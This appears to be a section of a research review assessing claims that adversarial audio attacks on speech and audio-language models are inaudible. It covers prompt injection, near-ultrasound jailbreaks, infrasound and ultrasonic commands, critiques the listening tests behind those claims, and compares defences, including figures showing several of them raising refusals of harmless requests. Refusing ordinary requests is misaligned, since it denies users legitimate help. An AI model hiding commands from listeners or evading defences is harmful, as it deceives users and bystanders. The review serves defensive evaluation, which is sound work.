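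### Do scores put sounds in the same order as people?

A score that is useless as a limit could still rank alterations correctly from least to most noticeable. Researchers check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking clips by score gives the same order as the listeners' ranking, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. A good result is close to 1 for SNR, where higher is better, and close to −1 for L∞, where lower is better.

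Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) report the largest such comparison in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They made 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips using six kinds of alteration, including added noise and changes in pitch, speed and loudness. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of whom had musical backgrounds, listened on their own headphones. At least five people rated each pair from "identical" to "dissimilar". In a second experiment, volunteers heard an original and two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original.

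Existing scores matched the ratings poorly, with rank correlations from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for the best score. Correlations with the forced choices were 0.26 for SNR, 0.31 for a score based on a model of hearing, and 0.44 for the best existing score. The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variation in listeners' choices unexplained.

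Liu and colleagues then trained their own model to treat an original clip and its altered version as similar, and other clips as different. They used listeners' judgements to decide when to stop training, but not as the training target. The model reached 0.65 on pairs held back for testing. Those pairs contained the same six kinds of alteration, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar attack.

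The correlations are low partly because the study mixed different kinds of alteration. If someone speeds up a song slightly, its waveform soon falls out of step with the original and the SNR drops sharply, though listeners may find the two versions very similar. Some of the pitch changes were also several semitones, which almost everyone would notice. The study is strong evidence that SNR can't rank different kinds of alteration, but weaker evidence about how well it ranks louder and quieter versions of the same hiss.

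*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) compared calculated measures with listeners' ratings of 90 altered speech clips. The alterations added plain noise, added everyday sounds such as wind or traffic, or changed the voice's pitch or rhythm. Thirty students rated from 1 to 7 how similar the speaker sounded before and after. L∞ had a nearly perfect rank correlation with the ratings for plain noise (−0.92) but almost none for changes in pitch and rhythm (−0.01). Across all 90 clips, the correlation was −0.46 for L∞ and only 0.13 for a ratio equivalent to SNR.

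A score trained on similar listening data did much better, at 0.92 overall, but Duan and colleagues trained it on their own speech samples, so that figure may be too high. Another limitation is that listeners rated whether the voice sounded like the same person, and someone can hear loud traffic behind a voice without doubting whose it is.

Attack studies often introduce a new kind of alteration and report that it scores better than an old kind. The scores are least reliable for such comparisons between different kinds of alteration.

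PESQ has better evidence behind it. For *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), a paper about software that rates speech quality, 14 people each graded 80 original and altered clips from 1 to 5. PESQ had a linear correlation of 0.90 with the grades for individual clips and 0.96 with the averages for each type of clip. It tracked perceived quality closely in this set, but that does not show that the alterations were inaudible. Listeners gave every type of attacked clip significantly different grades from the originals, and the paper concludes that the attacks could not fully preserve quality.

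Volume can also change whether a score supports the claim that listeners don't notice added speech or only the claim that they don't fully understand it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added speech to videos to mislead a model that answers questions about them, and asked 16 people whether they noticed the voice and understood it. At a low volume, they missed the voice in 77.3% of ratings and never understood every word. At a medium volume, they noticed it in 69.6% of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3%. At a high volume, they always noticed it and understood every word in 82.6% of ratings.

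Listeners therefore usually heard the medium-volume speech without fully understanding it, a distinction that measuring its energy alone would not reveal. The attack succeeded 18.3% of the time with the added voice muted, 21.9% at the low volume and 54.7% at the high one. The paper suggests that speech people can't perceive may also affect models. The low-volume result supports this only weakly, because listeners noticed the voice at that volume in more than a fifth of ratings.

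### AudioHijack and the choice of reference

Chen and colleagues describe AudioHijack, their prompt injection attack, as "highly imperceptible to users", but they rely on calculated scores and plots of the sound, and state that their experiments involved no human subjects. Across 13 speech-language systems, the attack produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in an average of 79% to 96% of attempts, depending on the behaviour.

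For altered speech, Chen and colleagues report an SNR of 29.3 dB, a mel-cepstral distance of 4.2, a PESQ of 3.16 and an STOI of 0.92. The better of two simpler kinds of alteration scored 22.2 dB, 5.6, 2.23 and 0.90. The altered clips contain an echo, as though recorded in a room. To calculate the scores, they compared these clips with versions of the originals that also had echo, which they considered fairer than comparing them with the original recordings.

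The total change to a recording then has two parts:

altered − original = (original with echo − original) + (altered − original with echo)

The published scores measure only the second part, although a listener who has the original could hear both.

Someone could report different SNRs for the same altered clip, depending on which recording they compare it with. Suppose the woman asking about the weather in Leeds recorded her question in a studio with no echo, and the alteration added an echo with a tenth of the power of her voice and other changes with a thousandth. The altered clip would have an SNR of about 30 dB compared with the version that has echo, and about 10 dB compared with the studio recording, assuming the two parts of the change are unrelated.

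That doesn't make 10 dB the right answer, because people are used to echo and a change that sharply lowers the SNR may not bother them. The right reference depends on the claim. A claim that people can't tell the altered clip from the original has to be tested against the original, with the echo counted as part of the alteration. If the claim is that the clip goes unnoticed, an ordinary recording with a similar echo is a reasonable comparison, because the listener may never have heard the original.

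Whether the echo would raise suspicion depends on the setting. The manager probably wouldn't be suspicious of it in a supplier's recording of a meeting. She might wonder about it in a professionally produced podcast, or if one colleague's voice on a call suddenly sounded as if it came from a bathroom. Listeners may remember how the original version of a well-known song sounds. Chen and colleagues found that music gave the highest SNR of their three kinds of carrier, but SNR doesn't measure whether a fan would notice a change to a favourite song.

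*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an older study of altered music, had a related problem. One of its methods for turning the altered data back into sound was noisy. The paper calls the SNR for that audio "quite misleading" because the conversion noise also masked the perturbation. When people compared altered songs with the originals, they noticed a difference in every pair on average, though most described it as a small background noise.

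AudioHijack's scores would be only modest evidence of imperceptibility even if the reference were undisputed. Two identical recordings get a PESQ of about 4.5, so AudioHijack's 3.16 implies some loss of quality compared with the version that has echo. That score is close to the 3.0 for the Polish speech with a possibly audible hiss. But PESQ may treat echo and hiss differently, because the ITU designed it for telephone networks and codecs. For the same reason, comparing AudioHijack with the simpler attacks is uncertain, since those add noise without an echo.

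Listening tests could resolve this question by using three versions of each clip: the original, the original with echo, and the altered one. An ABX test comparing the altered clip with the echoed original would show whether people can detect anything beyond the echo, and one comparing it with the plain original would show whether they can detect the change as a whole. A separate test on people who haven't been warned would be needed to show whether the attack goes unnoticed.

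## What about sounds above or below the range of human hearing?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker tries to hide an alteration behind a carrier. Some researchers instead claim that a sound goes unheard because it is too high or too low for human ears. Microphones can register some of these sounds, and in 2017 researchers published an attack that used them to give commands to voice assistants.

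Whether a sound is too high or too low to hear depends on the listener's ears, whereas masking depends on the other sounds present. Masking therefore changes from moment to moment, and an alteration hidden by its carrier may become audible in a pause. A sound outside the listener's hearing range needs no carrier and is inaudible even in a silent room. However, hearing range varies much more from person to person than masking does, so a television's whine might drive a girl out of the room while her parents never hear it.

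### Why "20 Hz to 20 kHz" is a convention

*Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* describes 20 Hz to 20 kHz as the range "traditionally accepted" for human hearing, while *Perception Mechanism of Bone-Conducted Ultrasound and Its Clinical Use* gives 16 Hz to 24 kHz. According to *Development of a Personal Ultrasound Exposimeter for Occupational Health Monitoring*, Germany separates audible sound from ultrasound at 16 kHz and France at 20 kHz, while people in the UK often use 17.8 kHz. The British figure comes from the practice of measuring noise in bands a third of an octave wide, because the band centred on 20 kHz starts at 17.8 kHz.

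Human hearing has no sharp cutoff at 20 kHz. *Public Exposure to Airborne Ultrasound and Very High Frequency Sound* (Leighton, Lineton and colleagues, 2020) explains that the middle ear passes on less sound as frequency rises. The frequency also begins to exceed the basilar membrane's highest natural frequency, so less of the cochlea responds. The hearing threshold climbs steeply above 10 kHz, but some people can still hear beyond 20 kHz. In one study the paper cites, of people aged 18 to 33, the best listeners heard a 24 kHz tone at 88 dB SPL. Safety rules and equipment partly determined where that study stopped.

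Terhardt's formula for the threshold in quiet fails badly at very high frequencies. Its last term grows with the fourth power of frequency, so at 24 kHz it gives about 332 dB SPL, a level no sound in air can reach. Software that relies on the formula at these frequencies can treat a sound as inaudible even though some people can hear it.

The lower limit of human hearing isn't sharp either. *On the potential sources of a low-frequency sound percept* reports that perception does not change suddenly as sounds pass into infrasound (usually defined as sound below about 20 Hz).

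### Who can hear near-ultrasound

*Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2021) tested 162 people with tones up to 20 kHz. The table shows the percentage of ears that responded.

| Age | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 78% | 52% |
| 31–40 | 64% | 20% | 8% |
| 41–50 | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| 51–60 | 31% | 3% | 0% |
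| 61–70 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are rough, since the youngest group had only 23 people. Wang and colleagues also accepted only people with no history of ear disease, noise exposure or smoking, so the general public probably hears these sounds less well. But an ear that doesn't respond in a hearing test might respond to a stronger tone.

Averages can mislead at these frequencies. In the youngest group, the median threshold seems to improve from 25 dB HL at 16 kHz to 10 dB HL at 20 kHz, probably because the median at 20 kHz excludes ears that could not hear the tone at all.

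Even people of the same age differ widely in how well they hear very high frequencies. Among people in their twenties, Leighton and colleagues report a gap of 85 dB at 20 kHz between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Listeners at the less sensitive end of that range need about 18,000 times as much sound pressure as those at the more sensitive end. At the frequencies used in an ordinary hearing test, the corresponding gap among young people was 15 to 20 dB. Age is also an unreliable guide to any one person's hearing, because about 5% of people in their forties hear a 20 kHz tone better than the typical person in their twenties.

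Children and teenagers generally hear very high-pitched sounds best. In *Audibility threshold for high frequencies in children*, nobody in a small group aged 7 to 12 had a threshold above 25 dB HL at any frequency from 9 to 18 kHz, and the group's average at 18 kHz was about 12 to 14 dB HL. In *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, a study of dental drill noise, 20 of the 25 teenagers and 16 of the 23 young adults could hear a sound made up entirely of components above 15 kHz, but none of the 14 older adults could.

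Standards on hearing and age have given less coverage to young people. The formula in ISO 7029 starts at age 18. *Audiometric data to be used*, a provisional list from April 2026 for the standard's next revision, includes 18 publications with data on people under 18.

### Hearing below 20 Hz

People can hear infrasound if it is strong enough. The wind-turbine paper gives average thresholds of about 88 dB SPL at 16 Hz, 96 dB SPL at 10 Hz and 124 dB SPL at 2 Hz. To hear sound at 10 Hz, the average listener therefore needs more than 60 times the sound pressure of ordinary conversation.

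People perceive infrasound differently from an ordinary tone. *Review of Audiovestibular Symptoms Following Exposure to Acoustic and Electromagnetic Energy* quotes descriptions such as "chugging" and "popping", and *Resting state network changes induced by experimental inaudible infrasound exposure* says that people report pressure on the eardrum or resonance in the body. A listener asked only whether she heard any noise might not mention the pressure or resonance.

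Thresholds for the same infrasound frequency can differ by up to 20 dB between people, but age matters much less than it does for near-ultrasound. According to the review of symptoms, people aged 50 to 60 have thresholds only 4 or 5 dB higher than the median young person's. An older person who can't hear an 18 kHz tone may therefore notice infrasound about as well as a young person does.

### By-products that people can hear

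All loudspeakers distort sound, and the distortion can add sounds at frequencies where people hear well. Suppose a loudspeaker plays a 10 Hz tone at 90 dB SPL, which is below the average hearing threshold for that frequency. If distortion adds a 40 Hz tone with 2% of the original tone's pressure, the added tone will be at about 56 dB SPL. The threshold at 40 Hz is about 48 dB SPL by Terhardt's formula, so the listener would hear a low hum even though she can't hear the original tone.

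Researchers who study infrasound need low-distortion playback equipment. Otherwise, they might measure the threshold for hearing the distortion and mistake it for that of the infrasound. Friedrich, Joost and colleagues (2023) used such a system in *Temporal integration of infrasound at threshold*.

By-products can also occur at high frequencies. Leighton and colleagues note that equipment can produce subharmonics, which are tones at a fraction of the intended frequency, and that very strong ultrasound may produce them in the middle ear. But at the levels they consider, studies suggest that people who hear tones up to 24 kHz are hearing the tones themselves.

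An audiogram can't show whether a particular attack is audible, because someone who can't hear near-ultrasound may still hear the sounds a cheap loudspeaker adds when playing it. Researchers therefore need to test whether people hear the attack through the kind of loudspeaker the attacker would use.

### Complaints about sounds that others cannot hear

In 2019, pupils aged 14 to 18 at a school near Seattle complained that a high-pitched sound in their classroom was giving them headaches. The school's administrators, teachers and maintenance workers heard nothing. According to Leighton and colleagues, the pupils' teacher recorded the room and found a steady tone at 18 kHz. Maintenance workers traced it to a faulty motion sensor meant to operate at 40 kHz. When they removed it, the pupils noticed the difference immediately.

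Many other devices make such sounds. Some shops use high-pitched deterrents to drive teenagers away. Many public-address systems emit a tone near 20 kHz while checking that their loudspeakers work, and published measurements of these tones range from 43 to 82 dB SPL. The loudest exceed the 70 dB SPL limit that an international commission recommends for public exposure in this band.

People who can hear these sounds often dislike them. In laboratory tests, listeners found very high tones more unpleasant than lower ones, even when the tones were equally loud. Some found a tone extremely unpleasant at only 10 or 20 dB above their hearing threshold. So a teenager who can hear the near-ultrasound from an attack may well complain about it.

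Her complaint may be ignored. Leighton and colleagues write that for years, family, friends and health professionals dismissed people who reported such sounds. A parent who hears nothing may assume that the child is imagining the sound, or may believe her but attribute it to a phone charger.

The evidence that near-ultrasound makes people ill is much weaker. Controlled studies have not reliably produced headaches or nausea, although ethical limits kept the exposures below some that people encounter in public. In one double-blind experiment, researchers measured each person's hearing threshold at 20 kHz, then played a tone at least 15 dB below it for 20 minutes. The volunteers had no more symptoms than during a sham exposure and could not tell the two apart.

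That experiment is also a good model for attack studies. The researchers knew what each volunteer could hear at the relevant frequency, so they could explain why nobody noticed the tone.

### SWhisper's listening test

In *Sirens' Whisper*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe SWhisper, a near-ultrasound jailbreak. They claim that people cannot distinguish it from background sound, and they tested this with an ABX experiment, which is the right kind of test for this claim.

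Thirty-two adults aged 21 to 63 sat about a metre from a loudspeaker. For each of five recorded backgrounds, they heard two labelled clips, one with the attack and one without. They then rated how similar the two clips sounded, from 1 for "clearly different" to 5 for "indistinguishable".

| Background | Correct answers | Mean similarity (out of 5) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 52.5% | 4.97 | 0.516 |
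| Quiet | 52.1% | 4.995 | 0.614 |
| Street | 49.2% | 4.92 | 0.829 |
| Restaurant | 48.3% | 4.985 | 0.718 |
| Office | 47.5% | 4.985 | 0.516 |

The text gives the lowest p-value as 0.523, but the table gives 0.516. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because both values are far above 0.05.

A high p-value does not show that a sound is inaudible (see the discussion of equivalence testing). Ling and colleagues are careful in places to say only that they found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the clips apart, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that the attack is "perceptually indistinguishable" from the background.

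The stronger wording may well be right for the listeners tested. The p-values match what 192 answers per background would produce, or six from each listener. Average accuracy across all five backgrounds was almost exactly 50%. If the answers were independent, 960 of them at that accuracy would rule out an average detection rate above about 5%.

The similarity ratings also make it unlikely that one person with sharp ears was hidden in the average. If 31 people had rated the quiet clips 5 and one had rated them 1, the mean would have been

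(31 × 5 + 1) / 32 ≈ 4.88

The actual mean was 4.995, so probably nobody in the group heard an obvious difference in the quiet condition.

The design may have made subtle differences harder to detect, because the unlabelled clip was not always an exact copy of a labelled one. It was either the plain background or one of six attack recordings. A listener who heard a whine in every attack clip would still have matched them easily, but one relying on a fainter cue found in only one recording might not have.

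The bigger problem is that nobody in the study was under 21, which leaves out the people most likely to hear near-ultrasound. The age range also doesn't show how many participants were in their twenties. If most of the 32 were over 40, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that few of them could have heard an 18 kHz tone in an ordinary hearing test, so their failure to hear the attack would be weak evidence that younger people couldn't hear it. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about whether middle-aged colleagues in a meeting would hear the attack, but poor evidence for a family with teenagers.

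The test also used only one playback level, about 70 dB at the listener's position. Turning up the volume or sitting closer to the loudspeaker could make the near-ultrasound or its by-products audible. Someone holding the phone that plays the sound might hear it when someone a metre away does not.

A better test would include teenagers, use several playback levels within safe limits, and measure each listener's hearing threshold at the frequencies used. It would also include a near-ultrasound tone strong enough for the listeners with the best hearing to hear, to confirm that the test was sensitive enough.

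### An attack below 20 Hz

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind T-SemAttack, make a similar claim about infrasound in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*. Their attack makes speech-language systems misunderstand audio but doesn't try to get harmful answers from them, so it isn't a jailbreak.

The largest reported effect was a drop of 67 percentage points, from 75% to 8%, in one model's accuracy at identifying the emotion in a voice. The other five models lost between 8 and 39 points on the same task, although several had been poor at it to begin with. On questions about speech, music and other sounds, the six models lost about 13 points on average.

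Audible white noise with the same energy did nearly as much damage as the attack. It reduced the first model's accuracy on the emotion task from 75% to 12%, and on the question-answering tasks the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The attack is more worrying than a noisy room only if people can't hear it, so the paper's main claim depends heavily on its listening test.

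For that test, 112 student volunteers rated how noticeable the noise was, from 1 for "completely imperceptible" to 7 for "highly noticeable". The attacked audio averaged 1.33, clean audio 1.17, and every other type of interference at least 3.75. Using students is less of a problem here than it would be for near-ultrasound, because hearing at very low frequencies changes little with age.

These ratings still don't show whether the attack is undetectable. If everyone had answered either 1 or 2, the averages would mean 33% of listeners reported at least a trace of noise in the attacked audio, compared with 17% for clean audio. An ABX test would show whether that difference was real.

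A more serious doubt is whether the infrasound reached the listeners' ears. They used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, and small loudspeakers reproduce infrasound poorly. Zhang and colleagues report no calibrated sound level. They warn that a laptop or phone can't be assumed to produce infrasound at the level their attack needs, and that a real attacker would need a source capable of very low frequencies. If the listeners' equipment removed most of the infrasound, the listeners were rating something close to the clean recording.

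The models had no such filter. Zhang and colleagues simulated what a microphone would receive and gave the altered audio directly to the models, so no loudspeaker or room weakened it. The experiment therefore shows that the models are sensitive to a signal in a file, and that people barely notice that file when it is played on everyday equipment. It doesn't show that people in a room would fail to hear a sound strong enough to disrupt a model across the room.

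The paper's calculated measure doesn't fill this gap. At most 0.08% of the added energy lay between 20 Hz and 8 kHz, which Zhang and colleagues take as the audible band. This measure treats 20 Hz as the lower limit of hearing and doesn't account for how loud the sound is. A 0.08% share is about 31 dB weaker than the total, but the ear's threshold falls by about 40 dB between 16 Hz and 40 Hz. If most of the energy in the audible band were near 40 Hz, a listener might hear it more easily than the infrasound itself.

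To test the claim properly, researchers would need a source that can produce infrasound with little distortion and a suitable microphone at the listener's position to confirm that the sound arrived. They would then have to play it, if that is safe, at the level the attack needs to work across a room, and ask listeners whether they felt pressure or vibration as well as whether they heard anything.

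## Can a system be made to ignore what people cannot hear?

Engineers can limit the audio a machine takes in to what people can hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tried this in *DOMPTEUR* with Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They accepted that a determined attacker would always find a way to fool a recogniser, in the worst case by replacing the recording with a spoken command, so they aimed to make any successful attack audible.

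### What Dompteur discards

Dompteur has two parts. One is a filter that uses the MPEG-1 model of hearing. It keeps a frequency component of the recording only if

level of the component > hearing threshold + Φ

The model calculates the threshold for each frequency at each moment, and Φ is a margin in decibels above it. With a margin of 0, the filter discards only sounds the average listener should be unable to hear. With a margin of 12 dB, it also discards sounds up to 12 dB above the threshold, many of which people can hear. If the hiss in the Leeds clip is 10 dB above the threshold, the filter at this setting removes it before it reaches the recogniser, even though a listener may notice it.

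The other part limits the frequency band. Kaldi normally takes in sound up to 8,000 Hz, while the researchers put the range of the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. After trying several bands, they kept 200 to 7,000 Hz. With this band, the word error rate on ordinary speech fell slightly, from 5.90% to 5.55%.

The researchers then trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech. Putting the filter in front of an existing recogniser would have worked less well. Ordinary Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when it was given filtered speech, so it had been relying partly on sound that people supposedly can't hear. Retraining largely removed this reliance. With a margin of 0, the retrained version's word error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

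### An attacker who knows about the filter

An attack hidden below the masking threshold should fail against Dompteur, because the filter removes the sounds that carry it. Schönherr's earlier masked attack did fail every time. In a harder test, the attacker knew everything about Dompteur, including the filter, and planned around it. The attacker had to alter 50 short speech recordings so that Dompteur would transcribe each one as the same false text. The researchers delivered the altered recordings as files, so room acoustics could not distort them.

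| System attacked | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 | none succeeded |

The researchers calculated the SNR for very short segments and averaged the results. A negative SNR means the perturbation had more energy than the speech.

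Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more perturbation energy on average than in the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, or about 270 times as much. This figure is the difference between the table's first row and its 12 dB row, so it compares an average over 37 recordings with an average over two.

With a margin of 0, every attack succeeded, and the average SNR was only about 5 dB worse than for the masked attack. Most of Dompteur's protection therefore comes from the margin, which discards sounds that people can hear.

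None of the 50 attacks succeeded at the strictest setting, but at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers warn that other recordings might work. At the strictest setting, the word error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%, compared with 5.55% for the version that only limits the frequency band. The difference is roughly one extra mistake in every 44 words, which might be tolerable for a voice command but irritating in the minutes of a long meeting.

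The band limit did less against an informed attacker. When the researchers switched off the masking filter and tried narrower bands, the attacker put the perturbation into the frequencies that remained, and the amount of noise hardly changed. Cutting off everything above 3,000 Hz did reduce the attacker's successes to 11 or 12 out of 20, but raised the word error rate to between 6.4% and 7.1%.

### What 355 listeners rated

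To check that people could hear the attacks, the researchers recruited 355 online workers for a MUSHRA test with speech, music and birdsong. For each recording, listeners rated the original, an anchor, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. The researchers chose recordings on which the 12 dB attack was cleanest, which made the test harder for Dompteur.

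The ratings differed greatly between versions. A statistical model based mainly on which version people heard accounted for 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. The researchers conclude that Dompteur forces attacks into the audible range.

MUSHRA measures how listeners rate a clip's quality, not whether they can detect a change. This matters less here than in a study claiming that an attack is inaudible, because people who consistently rate a clip far below the hidden original must be hearing a difference. But the percentages cover all six versions, including an untouched original and an anchor noisier than any of the attacks, so they would be high even if attacks on Dompteur sounded no worse than attacks on Kaldi. The SNR is better evidence on that point, since few people would miss a perturbation with 36 times the energy of the speech.

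Listeners could also compare the altered recording with the original. A family hearing only the altered version would hear noise, but not the command inside it, and might blame a bad recording. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider this work unfinished. Ideally, an attacker would have to change the recording so much that a person would hear the message too.

### Would it work for an assistant that also listens to music?

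Kaldi only has to transcribe speech, but an end-to-end assistant may also have to name a song, identify a bird or detect that the caller is upset.

The masking filter suits this wider job fairly well in principle, because its hearing model comes from music compression and people are happy to listen to music without the masked parts. The difficulty is the margin, since an assistant that ignores everything less than 12 dB above the threshold may miss a smoke alarm down the hall that people watching television can still hear.

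If the band limit were 200 to 7,000 Hz, the upper limit would remove little more than is already lost, because many end-to-end models use the encoder from OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, which receives nothing above 8,000 Hz. The lower limit would cause a problem, however, because it would remove the fundamental frequencies of most notes on a bass guitar.

Discarding sounds can also make an assistant less safe. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) point out in *AudioGuard* that some dangers are not in the words. A scream, the sound of someone handling a weapon or a child's voice can change what an assistant ought to do. Their safeguard therefore checks the waveform for such sounds and voices as well as the transcript. A filter designed around adult speech could block hidden commands but also remove some of the evidence that such a check needs.

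Dompteur's results are also mixed when music is the carrier. With a margin of 0, all 50 attacks succeeded, with an average SNR of 26 dB. Attacks on ordinary Kaldi that used no masking averaged 23 dB, so the filter hadn't made the attacks any noisier. With a margin of 12 dB, only three succeeded, with an average SNR of about 2 dB.

Knowledge of hearing can also help detect attacks. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) transcribe a recording, rebuild it from a compact description of what matters to a listener, and transcribe it again. If the two transcripts differ a lot, the system treats the recording as an attack. They report that this kind of rebuilding withstood a fully informed attacker better than simple compression or filtering. The method needs two transcripts, which an end-to-end assistant doesn't produce. Comparing the assistant's answers instead would be less reliable,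 because their wording may vary even without an attack.

The recent system most similar to Dompteur is ROSETok, which replaces the part of an end-to-end model that turns sound into tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who also developed T-SemAttack, trained it on about 97,000 hours of speech to represent noisy speech in the same way as clean speech, so it learns to disregard noise whether or not people can hear it. On a test of understanding spoken commands, a small language model using ROSETok scored 93.0 on clean speech and 62.4 under T-SemAttack. Further training on examples of the attack raised the score under attack to 77.9 and barely changed the score on clean speech. The best of the other tokenisers scored 35.0 under attack. However, T-SemAttack targets other encoders, so these scores don't show how ROSETok would perform against an attack designed for it.

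In the same paper, a plain band filter without retraining achieved little. Under T-SemAttack, the recogniser VibeVoice-ASR had a word error rate of 104% (the rate can exceed 100% because it also counts added words), and the filter reduced this only to 71%. On speech with ordinary random noise, the filter raised the error rate from about 4% to 20%.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that passing audio through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, stopped its attacks almost 100% of the time. Those attacks already existed, so attacks designed with the compression in mind would be a harder test.

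### What recent defences cost

Most defences for end-to-end models since 2025 don't try to make attacks audible. They try to make the model refuse.

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed pattern to the spectrum of every recording. The researchers choose the pattern to encourage refusals of harmful requests and confine it to frequency bands that matter little for understanding speech. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) finds the artificial neurons that react most strongly to an attack and replaces their values with those from a cleaned-up copy of the recording.

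Other methods change the model's internal representations. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) do this through training in *Reshaping Representation Space*, while *SARSteer* (2025) pushes the model towards refusal as it answers. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the model's middle layers whether a request is risky, and strengthens refusal in the later layers only if it is.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two simpler measures on ten open models: VoiceShield, a separate classifier that screens the audio first, and a written instruction telling the model to be careful.

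| Defence | Who measured the cost | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| ALMGuard | Jin and colleagues | Word error rate up from 6.85% to 8.70%; answer quality down from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10 |
| ALMGuard | Liao and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up 12.0 points |
| SPIRIT | Djanibekov and colleagues | Word error rate up from 2.64% to 3.15%; answer quality unchanged; three times the computation |
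| Reshaped representations | Yang and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up 0.88% |
| Reshaped representations | Liao and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up 11.3 points |
| SARSteer | Liao and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up 41.6 points |
| AEGIS | Liao and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up 5.3 points |
| VoiceShield | Feng and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up from 17.1% to 30.7% |
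| Written instruction | Feng and colleagues | Refusals of harmless requests up from 17.1% to 46.1% |

The figures from Liao, Jin and Djanibekov are all for Qwen2-Audio. Feng's are averages over ten models, and Yang's is also an average.

Liao and colleagues chose harmless requests that sound dangerous, as a question about killing weeds might. Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8% of them with no defence and nearly four in five with SARSteer, a rate that would make an assistant very safe but not very useful.

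The two results for reshaped representations differ by a factor of more than ten. One reason may be that Liao and colleagues retrained the rival methods on their own data and chose the benchmarks. Researchers also have less incentive to make rival methods perform well. Yang and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because they were measuring the drawbacks of their own method. An independent test of all these defences would be more convincing than either result.

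The choice of attack matters as much. Jin and colleagues found that ALMGuard cut the success rate of one waveform attack on Qwen2-Audio from 86.4% to 3.1%. In Liao's tests on the same model, it stopped almost none of the attacks. Many of those attacks used persuasive wording or several speakers, with no hidden signal, and ALMGuard also did poorly against persuasive speech in Jin's tests. A defence against altered sound shouldn't be expected to stop someone from persuading an assistant with ordinary speech.

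SPIRIT's good safety results and small loss of answer quality come from slightly different systems. To measure safety, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original, unattacked recording, which a real service wouldn't have. To measure the loss of quality, they used a copy cleaned by noise-reduction software. Noise reduction alone raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%, but lowered answer quality from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. Their scoring may also have counted meaningless answers as safe.

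### Few defences have faced an informed attacker

Jin and colleagues tested a defence called ALMGuard on the model LLaMA-Omni, where it reduced an attack's success rate from 78.1% to 2.9%. When the attacker took the defence into account, the rate was only 11.9% lower than with no defence, so about two-thirds of attempts still worked. The five other defences they tested did worse, with attack success rates above 70%. Smoothing the audio even helped the attacker, perhaps because designing the attack to withstand smoothing made it more robust.

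Without that test, ALMGuard would have looked like a nearly complete solution. The other results in the table deserve the same suspicion until someone deliberately tries to get around those defences. Liao and colleagues say they did not cover attacks aimed at AEGIS itself. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that SPIRIT faced a very capable attacker, but the attacker knew the model and not the defence. *SARSteer* reports tests against two "adaptive attacks", on 50 samples each, in which the defence cut attack success from 58% to 10% and from 14% to 6%. It describes these as text attacks carried over into audio, so they don't test whether someone could shape a sound to defeat SARSteer. Feng and colleagues also left out informed attackers with full access to the model, and they call for future defences to be tested against attackers who adapt.

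Dompteur's test is still unusual because it measured how noisy the attack had to become as well as how often it worked. If an attacker can beat a defence only with loud noise, people in the room still have a chance to stop the attack.

### Sounds that arise inside the microphone

All these defences work on the recording, which may be too late for a sound above the range of hearing. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the air pressure, but real microphones deviate slightly, so strong ultrasound can make them produce new components at ordinary speech frequencies. These components exist only as a voltage inside the device, so nobody in the room hears them.

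In the recording the software receives, these components may look like ordinary speech, because they lie within the speech band and may be well above the calculated hearing threshold. Dompteur would keep them because its filter estimates what a person would hear in the recording, not what people heard in the room.

The remedy has to act earlier. *DolphinAttack* (2017), the study that drew attention to ultrasonic commands, recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound and noted that one phone already resisted the commands well. For existing microphones, it proposed a module that detects the ultrasound before the device filters it out and cancels the command it has produced. According to the paper, this would not affect normal use, because ordinary speech has no matching ultrasound. *SUAD* (2025) also uses the microphone's imperfect response, and reports a defence that leaves voice assistants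 working normally.

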